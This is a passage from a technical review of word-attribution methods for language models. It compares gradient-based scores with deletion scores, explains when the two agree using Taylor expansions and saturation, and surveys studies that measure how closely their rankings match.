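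| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, stories | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, translation | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, stories | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, translation | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B, stories | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B, translation | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
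| Gemma 3 4B, stories | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

For each row, Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope, passage by passage, with the better of the two older methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The best Scope was always Fisher or Temperature. It did significantly better in 10 of 12 cases. On translation, the result for Qwen 2.5 1.5B was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better for Gemma 3 4B.

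Scores without a target did surprisingly well, given that the test measures the probability of one particular word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that change the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. The clearest evidence comes from comparing Fisher with Semantic Scope, which differ only in the direction they use. Fisher did better in all 12 rows, by 0.01 to 0.14.

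But the logit may be a poor target. Semantic Scope responds to changes that raise all logits equally, which have no effect on the log-probability that the test measures. Fisher Scope is unaffected by such changes, and so is the gradient norm of the loss, which, unlike Fisher Scope, uses the target token. The comparison doesn't include the loss gradient, so it isn't clear how much of Fisher Scope's advantage comes from explaining the whole distribution.

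Liu and colleagues suggest that the exception may come from the design of Gemma 3, which has five layers of local attention for every layer that covers the whole text. Gradients may therefore reach distant German words by different routes than nearby English ones, which could affect the methods differently. They leave the question open, and two of their results count against this explanation. Integrated gradients did badly on the same task in the smaller Gemma 3 model, scoring 0.87 against 1.39 for Fisher. The exception also disappeared when the researchers replaced tokens with a padding token instead of zeros. Temperature then scored 0.48 on Gemma 3 4B, Fisher 0.46 and integrated gradients 0.42, so the exception seems to depend at least partly on how the test removes words.

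The ten significant gains are small, between 0.03 and 0.16. In those cases, the better of the two older methods beat random scores by 0.6 to 1.4, so the gains amount to about 4 to 15 percent of that lead. The smallest gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of three Scopes and the better of two older methods on the same passages they used for the comparison. Replacing the logit with the Fisher direction added only 0.01 to 0.02 in the two Llama models, but 0.07 to 0.14 in the two Qwen models.

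## When a small change predicts a removal

Gradients take less computation than deletion scores, but they describe the effect of tiny changes. It would be convenient if they also predicted the effect of removing each word, and we can use calculus to work out when they do.

### Removal as a move of the embedding

Let x be the embedding of "keys", and hold the other words fixed. Most ways of removing the word add a vector d to x. Setting the embedding to zero gives d = −x. Replacing the word with a placeholder, or with a substitute such as "key", gives d = m − x, where m is the replacement's embedding. Deleting the word and closing the gap also shifts every later word by one place, so it can't be described as a change to x alone.

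If the output q is smooth, a Taylor series gives its value after the move:

q(x + d) = q(x) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient itself changes as the embedding moves. The effect of the removal is the fall in output, q(x) − q(x + d). A dot product equals the two vectors' lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so

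effect of removal = ‖g‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ − ½ dᵀHd − higher-order terms

where θ is the angle between the gradient and −d. When the embedding goes to zero, −d is the embedding itself.

The gradient norm is only the factor ‖g‖, so it leaves out the length of the move, the angle between the move and the gradient, and the Hessian term and all higher-order terms. Those later terms matter more for long moves, because doubling d doubles the first-order term but quadruples the second-order one.

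Gradient times input is the whole first-order term for zeroing. It ranked "two" above "keys" in the invented two-dimensional example, and splitting the scores into their factors shows why:

| Word | Gradient norm | Length of embedding | cos θ | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.2 | 4.12 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| "keys" | 0.6 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| "cabinet" | 0.5 | 2.06 | −0.39 | −0.40 |

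Although "two" has the smallest gradient, its embedding is the longest and points almost exactly along that gradient.

### Conditions for agreement

If the output is linear in a word's embedding, the Hessian and all higher derivatives with respect to that embedding are zero, so gradient times input exactly equals the effect of zeroing the word. This holds even in a nonlinear model, as long as the output changes linearly while this one embedding shrinks to zero and the other words stay fixed.

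The estimate also has to assume the same kind of removal as the deletion score. If a placeholder with embedding m replaces the word, the exact result for a linear model is g·(x − m). With m = (1, 1), this is zero for "keys", whereas gradient times input gives 0.60, so gradient times input is wrong here even for a linear model.

Even with linearity, a gradient norm is guaranteed to rank words in the same order as removal only if ‖d‖ cos θ is about the same for every word. The smaller the gap between two words' norms, the closer their values of ‖d‖ cos θ must be. "Keys" and "cabinet" have norms of 0.6 and 0.5, so their order reverses if ‖d‖ cos θ is just over 20 percent larger for "cabinet".

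There is little reason to expect such similar angles. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√n in size with any given vector, or 0.02 for 2,000 dimensions. If embeddings pointed in directions unrelated to their gradients, the first-order effect of zeroing a word would typically be about 2 percent of the gradient norm times the embedding length. That percentage would vary severalfold between words by chance, and the sign of the effect would be random. Embeddings are trained, so their angles are probably not random, but nothing in training makes the angles equal.

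### Three small examples

These examples isolate the effects of length, curvature and angle:

| Output | Input | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) | x₁ | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| | x₂ | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| | x₃ | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| tanh(3a) + 0.5b at a = b = 1 | a | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| | b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2v at the embedding (u, v) = (1, 0) | the word | 2 | 0 | 0 |

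The product is the example that You and colleagues used to compare deletion with relevance propagation. Setting any factor to zero makes the whole product zero, yet the gradient for the 2 is twice as large as the gradient for the 4. The gradients differ only because the 4 is twice as far from zero. The product is linear in each factor when the other two are fixed, so gradient times input gives the exact effect of removing a factor.

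The second output contains tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At a = 1, the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 3 × (1 − tanh² 3), or 0.03. The gradient norm therefore ranks b first, but zeroing a removes 0.995, about twice as much as zeroing b. This is called saturation. The input a has already had nearly its full effect, so changing it slightly makes almost no difference. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't change the ranking, because both inputs are 1.

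Adding the second-order term doesn't help much either. The second derivative with respect to a is −0.18, which raises the estimate for a from 0.03 to 0.12, still far below the 0.5 for b. Nine tenths of the rise in tanh(3a) happens before a reaches 0.5, and the derivatives at a = 1 barely reflect it. Integrated gradients samples the slope from 0 to 1, so with enough steps it gives the correct 0.995.

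In the last example, the gradient is (0, 2) and the embedding is (1, 0), so they are at right angles. The word has the highest gradient norm outside the product, but removing it changes nothing.

### Where saturation arises in a transformer

The attention softmax is the most important source. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that if only one position's raw score changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, which is flat at both ends. The slope at weight w is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 at w = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at w = 0.99.

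Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.99 on "keys", and removing the word would lower its raw score by 9.2. The weight would fall to about 0.01, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0099 × 9.2, or 0.09. The gradient through the weights is therefore close to zero when a head relies almost entirely on one word, though the word can still have a gradient through its value vector. Redundant words can also cancel the gradient inside a head, as in GIM's self-repair example, but saturation can happen with only one word.

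The sigmoid is equally flat at its bottom end. Many heads in large models put nearly all their weight on the first token, which leaves every other word with a weight close to zero. A small change to one of those words hardly affects the weights, but a large change might.

Feedforward blocks can saturate as well. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is zero whenever the inputs sum to less than 2. At (0, 0) both gradients are zero, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. They add that integrated gradients also gives zero if the baseline is (−1, −1), but this is not much of a failure, because the output is zero at both ends of the path and there is no change to divide between the inputs. The gradient more clearly fails to predict the effect of deletion when a word keeps a unit switched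 off. In ReLU(1 − a) at a = 2, the gradient is zero, but removing a (setting it to 0) raises the output to 1.

Normalization layers particularly affect gradient times input because they rescale the vector at each position to a standard size. Halving the vector before such a layer leaves the result unchanged, so the slope in the vector's own direction, which gradient times input measures, is zero. The final score needn't be zero, because the embedding also bypasses the layer as part of the running vector, but the score omits the embedding's effect through the first such layer.

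The softmax that produces the probabilities also flattens out when the model is confident. If zeroing a word lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.50, the log-odds fall by 4.6. If that fall is linear, the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by only 0.05 nats, but it actually rises by 0.68. If the log-odds are linear in every word, this flattening makes all the estimates too small without changing their order, since a larger fall in log-odds always means a larger rise in loss.

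### The same estimate inside the network

Researchers also use the first-order estimate for components inside a model. Activation patching replaces an internal value, such as one attention head's output, with the value from a second text and records how the model's output changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two values by the gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate it for every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, report that this method beat existing automated methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a task. According to Nanda, the estimate is decent for small pieces such as head outputs but bad for the whole running vector. Word scores may be inaccurate for the same reason, because a word's embedding is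 the whole running vector at its position before the first layer.

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared the estimates with real patching in a model with 12 billion parameters. Many of the important components that the estimates missed were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights considerably, which points to saturation. They address this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which adds less than two forward passes of compute. They also found that estimates can fail when effects cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect, through later layers, of −0.9. The total is 0.1, but if the estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is only 0.01. To disrupt such cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer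 at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. A word's embedding also reaches the output by many routes, so the same error can probably occur in gradient scores for words.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) apply the estimate to about 2 million directions in a model's activations to find those behind a harmful answer. They multiply the gradient along each direction by how far the activation is from its average. They warn that the result is poor on the plateau of a sigmoid. They also distinguish directions that could cause an answer from those that did. A gradient alone picks out the first kind, while the second must also have been active. Gradient norm and gradient times input differ in the same way.

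### Relevance propagation in BERT

Layer-wise relevance propagation is another way to approximate deletion with a single backward pass. It divides the output among the inputs one layer at a time. In a linear layer, each input's share, called its relevance, is proportional to what it contributed. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the word scores add up to the output.

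Attention needs additional rules because it multiplies weights by values and passes raw scores through a softmax. AttnLRP, one of the methods compared with GIM, splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion. The resulting rule is gradient times input on the raw scores, so it should have the same difficulty with large changes. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values, so none passes through the softmax.

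You and colleagues used the difference between the two variants to test whether the softmax is at fault. They took versions of BERT trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, from a dataset of sentences (SST) and one of full reviews (IMDB). They masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these deletion scores with the scores from each method. The average correlations were:

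| Method | Sentences (SST) | Full reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On single sentences, ignoring the softmax more than doubled the agreement with deletion. On full reviews it made almost no difference.

The researchers then bypassed the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On single sentences, bypassing it in layers 1 to 6 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29, and bypassing it in layers 7 to 12 raised it to 0.55, slightly higher than bypassing it in all 12. The best single layer to change was layer 10. They conclude that the middle and late layers cause most of the error. The results on full reviews support this conclusion less well. Bypassing the softmax in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and changing the first seven to nine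 layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30.

The first-order expansion appears to fail when raw scores are large but similar. If two positions both have a raw score of 10, each gets a weight of 0.5. Setting one score to zero reduces that position's weight by about 0.5, but the slope of 0.25 predicts a fall of 2.5, five times its entire weight. So a first-order estimate can overestimate the change in the middle of the sigmoid as well as underestimate it at the ends.

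Like the softmax, multiplication on its own can evidently make AttnLRP and integrated gradients disagree with deletion. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits using attention without a softmax, AttnLRP's correlation with deletion was 0.07 or −0.07, depending on the order in which the network multiplied its matrices. The correlation for integrated gradients was −0.37 with either order.

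The experiment provides limited evidence about gradients, partly because it did not include gradient norms or plain gradient times input. The researchers also divided each set of scores by its sum before comparing them, which reverses the sign of the correlation if exactly one of the two sums is negative. This could partly explain why the average correlation for integrated gradients is close to zero.

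Agreement with single deletions isn't necessarily the right goal, either. In another test, the researchers removed tokens cumulatively, once from the top of each ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the gap between the two curves. On full reviews, the gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP and only 3.14 for the deletion scores themselves, likely because a long review usually expresses its verdict more than once.

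### Adding second derivatives

If the gradient misses curvature, an obvious remedy is to measure the curvature. Pramanik and colleagues do this with a method called HETA, which also uses attention weights and deletion. The score of a word is

gate × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × masking effect)

The gate is a version of attention rollout that also accounts for the size of the value vectors. The masking effect is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the word, so it is a deletion score computed over the whole distribution.

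The curvature term measures the size of the second derivatives for the word's embedding. For 512 tokens with 4,096 dimensions each, the full Hessian has more than 4 trillion entries, far too many to compute. But a program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without constructing it, using about as much compute as a few backward passes. HETA multiplies it by random vectors of 1s and −1s and averages the sizes of the results.

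To justify the method, Pramanik and colleagues show that the error of the first-order estimate is at most half the largest curvature along the move times the square of the move's length. They also claim that the error must exceed some minimum whenever the curvature is strong in every direction, but this fails if the curvature is positive in some directions and negative in others. For example, if the output curves upward along one axis and equally downward along another, the two effects cancel on a diagonal move, and the second-order error is zero.

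The curvature term has no sign and ignores both the length and the direction of the move, so it doesn't estimate the removal effect. In the tanh example, it would be 0.18 for a and zero for b. This ranks a first, as removal does, but misses b's effect, which is exactly linear. HETA has no gradient term, so it depends on masking to detect linear effects.

The size of HETA's reported advantage depends on the test. These results are for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on texts where distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". One test perturbs the input according to the scores and measures how much the output distribution shifts. The other deletes tokens in ranked order and measures the loss of probability. Higher is better in both:

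| Method | Perturbation test | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.52 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 0.54 |
| ReAgent | 1.68 | 0.57 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 0.60 |

HETA did more than five times as well as integrated gradients in the first test but only about 15 percent better in the second. Another method, GiLOT, reached 0.59 in the second test. A third measure compares the share of the score on relevant text with the share on irrelevant text. It must lie between −1 and 1 by definition, but the paper reports values as high as 5.10, so those results are hard to interpret.

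The most informative comparisons change one part of HETA at a time. Replacing the second derivatives with squared gradients lowered its score on a deletion test from 0.61 to 0.52, which suggests that curvature contains useful information. In another test, averaged over four models, the full method scored 0.63. Removing curvature lowered the score to 0.53, removing masking lowered it to 0.49, and removing the gate lowered it to 0.45, so curvature was the least important of the three parts.

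Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA takes 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens on one A100 graphics card, compared with 240 seconds for the version with squared gradients. At 2,048 tokens, HETA takes 1,230 seconds. Approximating the Hessian and processing the text in overlapping windows reduces this to 580 seconds and lowers the deletion-test result from 0.58 to 0.55.

These times look too low. Masking every token in 1,000 texts of 512 tokens takes about half a million forward passes, which at the reported times means more than 1,100 per second. For a model of this size, that requires roughly 20 times the card's peak 16-bit speed, so the times probably leave out some of the computation. Even if computing the second derivatives took no time, HETA would still need one masked run per token, and gradients were meant to make those runs unnecessary.

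## How far the two rankings agree in measurements

Calculus shows that gradient and deletion scores can rank words differently, but not how often they do so in trained models. To find out, researchers compute several scores for the same texts. They usually compare the resulting rankings, because a gradient norm of 0.6 and a deletion score of 0.41 nats have different units.

The most common measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of words. A pair is concordant if both scores put the two words in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders:

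tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

In the running example, "two", "keys" and "cabinet" had gradient norms of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 and deletion scores of 0.09, 0.41 and −0.05 (all invented). Both scores rank "keys" first, but the gradient norm ranks "cabinet" second and the deletion score ranks "two" second. The two rankings therefore put two of the three pairs of words in the same order and one in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau of (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means that both scores put three quarters of the pairs in the same order.

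Some studies use Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. For these three words, a Spearman value of 0.5 describes the same agreement as a tau of 0.33.

### Recurrent classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradient and deletion scores to test whether attention explains predictions. Their tasks included judging sentiment, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer. For comparison, they also trained a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

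Their gradient score is the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed, rather than a gradient norm. For deletion, they removed a word and measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all output probabilities. Neither score has a sign. If removing "keys" changes the probability of "are" from 0.60 to 0.40, "is" from 0.15 to 0.40, and everything else from 0.25 to 0.20, the distance is half of 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.25.

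These are some of the average values of tau. A range means that the average differed between classes:

| Task | Gradient and attention, LSTM | Deletion and attention, LSTM | Gradient and attention, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
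| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The paper reports only how much the correlation between gradient and deletion scores exceeds each score's correlation with attention. In the LSTM, it was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between deletion and attention, and about 0.25 higher than the correlation between gradient and attention. Those two correlations average about 0.29 and 0.32 over all the tasks, so the correlation between gradient and deletion was probably between 0.5 and 0.6. The two scores would then put 75 to 80 percent of word pairs in the same order. SNLI was the only task where gradient and deletion did not agree more with each other than with attention.

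This estimate is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from small recurrent classifiers. Holding the attention weights fixed may also have lowered the agreement, because deleting a word changes those weights.

### From recurrent networks to a transformer

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, repeated the comparison with newer methods and a second model, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They included neither gradient norms nor single deletions. The closest pair is integrated gradients and LIME, which used 1,000 randomly masked versions of each text. The average values of tau, over 500 texts from each dataset, were:

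| Dataset | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Sentences from reviews (SST-2) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Question pairs (Quora) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The two models classified film reviews about equally well (87 and 89 percent correct), but the methods' agreement almost disappeared in DistilBERT. Agreement fell even more between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backward through the network. On SST-2, their correlation was 0.87 in the recurrent model and 0.05 in DistilBERT.

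Jain and Wallace found that gradient and deletion scores agreed with each other better than with attention, and this was part of their case against attention. In DistilBERT, however, the other methods had a lower average correlation with each other (0.11) than with attention rollout (0.17). Neely and colleagues conclude that a method shouldn't be judged by its agreement with other methods. They argue that a ranking may capture only a small part of a model's behavior, so several rankings may be equally faithful. Several may also be equally plausible to a person. For example, if two words together indicate a contradiction, it isn't clear which is more important. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about attention. The conclusion seems right, since two methods can also agree because they share a flaw.

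### Overlap among the top words

A developer rarely reads a whole ranking. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, who typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all said that the scores themselves were not comparable between methods, so the researchers defined measures based on the k highest-ranked features:

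- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k.
- Rank agreement counts only the features that also have the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign in both, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position.

Rank agreement is strict. If one method puts an extra word at the top of a list of 11 and moves the others down by one, feature agreement is still 10/11, but rank agreement is zero.

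Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts news by topic. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length, which implies about 44 words per text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is low but still above the average of 1/44, or about 0.02, for two random rankings of 44 words. For feature agreement, they highlighted a score of 0.61 between plain gradients and gradient times input, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

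LIME had Spearman correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, while KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random deletions, had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. Both methods delete words in combination, so some of the disagreement with gradients depends on how each method uses its deletions. LIME isn't always the closer match. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares explanations of text summaries, reports a Spearman correlation of only 0.15 between LIME and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based method related to Shapley values. The highest correlation in that paper was 0.64, between attention and DeepLIFT.

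### How people chose between conflicting scores

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which one they would rely on. The explanations were for a network that predicted criminal defendants' risk category from seven facts, such as age and number of prior crimes. The results may not carry over to text.

Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements they saw involving it, compared with 7 percent for gradient times input. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date. One participant, for example, saw no reason to believe that a gradient holds except very locally. In another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23 percent they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

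Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half relied on personal rules, such as using a favorite method, and five described no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness. Choosing by intuition favors scores that look plausible over scores that are faithful to the model, which is risky when a developer is looking for unexpected behavior.

### Language models

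Oh and Schuler's score measures how much the next token's log-probability falls when one input token's contribution is subtracted from the logits. They compared it with attention weights, gradient norms and norms of gradient times input, using a 125-million-parameter version of the language model OPT and two collections of English text. The larger collection provided 163 million pairs of scores. They took gradients of the same log-probability, so a difference in target can't explain any disagreement between their score and the gradient scores.

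All the correlations were weak, though gradient norms correlated more strongly than attention weights did. Oh and Schuler point out that gradient norms approach zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token. This doesn't change the ranking within a prediction, but they pooled all predictions into one Pearson correlation, where differences in scale between predictions count as disagreement. The pooled correlation could therefore understate how well the rankings within each prediction match. It could also overstate the match, because their own score tended to be smaller for confident predictions too, and a shared trend raises a pooled correlation. They never removed a word and ran the model again, so the result is only indirect evidence about ordinary deletion.

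For each predicted word, they also took the highest-scoring context word and tested what best explained the size of its score. The strongest factor was collocation, meaning how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, as with "wedding" and "groom". Grammatical relations explained less, and whether the two words referred to the same thing explained very little.

The highest-scoring words matched grammatically related words 56 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for random words from the same sentence. For subjects, the relation that matters in the running sentence, the figures were 61 and 40 percent. The score identified earlier mentions of singular proper nouns 61 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for a simple rule, apparently because texts often repeat names word for word. It did worse than the rule for personal pronouns (27 against 37 percent).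 Oh and Schuler analyzed only their own score in this way, so it isn't clear whether gradient norms are highest for the same kinds of words.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) makes a more recent comparison. Its score is the log-ratio between the response's probability with the original token and its average probability over all possible substitutes. The weights for this average come from the language model itself, using Bayes' rule to combine how probable each substitute is after the preceding words with how well it predicts the rest of the prompt. This method needs no second model to propose substitutes, but it requires a calculation for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

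Shilpika and colleagues tested the gradient-norm score and occlusion, which is the single-word deletion score, on six models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They also tested gradient times input, Gradient SHAP, LIME and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They measured how well each method did on four tests of faithfulness, but not how far the methods agreed with each other. The experiment used only seven prompts, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters.

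None of these studies reports a rank correlation between gradient norms and deletion scores for a large current model. It would be straightforward to measure for a model with open weights, since each text needs only one backward pass, plus one extra forward pass for each word.

### Why a low correlation is hard to interpret

Most words in a long text matter little to a given prediction, and their order is often close to random. Tau nevertheless counts every pair equally. Suppose that two scores agree perfectly on the k words that matter, rank them above all the others, and order the remaining words at random. Pairs of unimportant words then cancel on average, so the expected tau is the share of pairs that contain at least one important word:

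expected tau = 1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If two rankings put the same five words first in the same order and order the rest at random, their expected Kendall's tau is 0.47 for a sentence of 19 words, the average length in Jain and Wallace's SST data, but only 0.06 for a film review of 179 words, the average in IMDB. A developer who reads only the top five words would see no disagreement in either case.

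Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness but doubt that it explains their results. Irrelevant words should lower the correlation between gradient and deletion scores as much as the correlations with attention, but they didn't. The results for DistilBERT support this reply, because the recurrent model's scores agreed well on film reviews from the same dataset. Still, small scores could be noisier in some models and methods than in others. Comparing only the top k words reduces the problem but requires choosing k, and a list of 11 words from a short news text probably includes several that hardly matter.

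Text length also affects statistical significance, so a significant correlation in a long text can be very weak. With 19 words, tau must exceed about 0.33 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. With 2,188 words, the average length of Jain and Wallace's records of patients with anemia, 0.03 is enough. All the correlations between deletion scores and attention were significant for those records, compared with 47 percent for SST, although the averages were not very different (0.42 to 0.44 for the records and 0.33 to 0.34 for SST).

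The signs of the deletion scores can also lower the correlation. In an invented example, the gradient norms for "are" against "is" rank "keys" first, "cabinet" second and "two" third, while the deletion scores for the same contrast are 1.39 for "keys", −0.45 for "cabinet" and 0.30 for "two". The deletion scores put "cabinet" last, so tau is 0.33. Taking their absolute values moves "cabinet" to second place and raises tau to 1, meaning that the two rankings are identical.

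Changing the target can have an even larger effect. In the earlier invented table of deletion scores for "The", "keys", "to" and "cabinet", the ranking for the logit of "are" and the ranking for its loss have a tau of zero, even though both come from the same four deletions.

### Patterns that recur

In every text comparison that reports a figure, gradient-based and deletion-based scores agree more often than they would by chance. The agreement is usually moderate in recurrent models and weak in DistilBERT.

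Agreement tends to fall as models mix more information between words. Jain and Wallace found that gradients matched attention much better in a model that didn't mix information between words than in an LSTM. LIME also matched integrated gradients better in a recurrent model than in DistilBERT on all five datasets. Krishna and colleagues found a similar tendency in tabular data, where disagreement was at least as strong in a neural network as in logistic regression.

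The evidence is less clear on whether scores agree better when a few words determine the answer. Jain and Wallace suggest that they do for tweets about drug side effects and for records of diabetes. The correlation between deletion and attention was 0.40 for tweets that report a side effect and 0.29 for the others. But for hospital records it was lower when the patient had diabetes (0.38) than otherwise (0.44). Neely and colleagues found higher agreement on single texts than on pairs of texts in their recurrent model (0.42 against 0.23), but their averages don't imply higher agreement on single texts in DistilBERT.

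Methods with similar formulas usually agree best. In Krishna and colleagues' tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Both methods in the second pair multiply by the input or by its distance from a baseline, as does Jain and Wallace's gradient score. The estimated correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between that score and deletion may therefore not hold for gradient norms.

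## Whether a text with a missing word is a fair test

When gradient and deletion scores disagree, the deletion score may be wrong. Deleting "keys" from "The two keys to the cabinet" leaves an ungrammatical phrase, so the score combines the effect of losing the word's information with the effect of broken grammar on the model's prediction. In an invented example, "keys" scores 0.41 nats. If any similar break in the grammar would have lowered the probability of "are" from 0.60 to 0.50, then 0.18 of those nats come from the broken grammar rather than the loss of "keys" itself.

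A text with a missing word is often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts in the model's training data. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example of the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with a padding marker lowered a classifier's confidence in its verdict from 0.979 to 0.890, but replacing the comma with "a" lowered it only to 0.977. The comma looks important only because the padding marker is unusual. Kim and colleagues expect such errors to make unimportant words score too high, since networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

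### Nonsense that keeps the prediction

A model can also keep its prediction when words are missing. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring word and rescored the rest for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They scored words by gradient times input, and report that this selected the same words for removal as actual deletion did.

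The researchers tested three models. One answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), one judged the relation between two sentences (SNLI), and one answered questions about pictures (VQA). They removed words only from the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence, and tried several orders of removal to find the shortest version. On average, 2.3 words were left in SQuAD, 1.5 in SNLI and 2.3 in VQA, with little or no loss of confidence. When they cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

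People could make much less of the remains. The last column below shows how often they preferred the reduced text to one of the same length made by removing words at random:

| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text | Preferred to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
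| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

One question asked where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named the practice sites of both teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score of any word in the question. Without it, the question doesn't specify a team, but the model still gave the original answer with about the same confidence. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the model rather than in the score, which seems right. The model did not need the word, so the low score is faithful to the model, even though it is implausible to a human reader.

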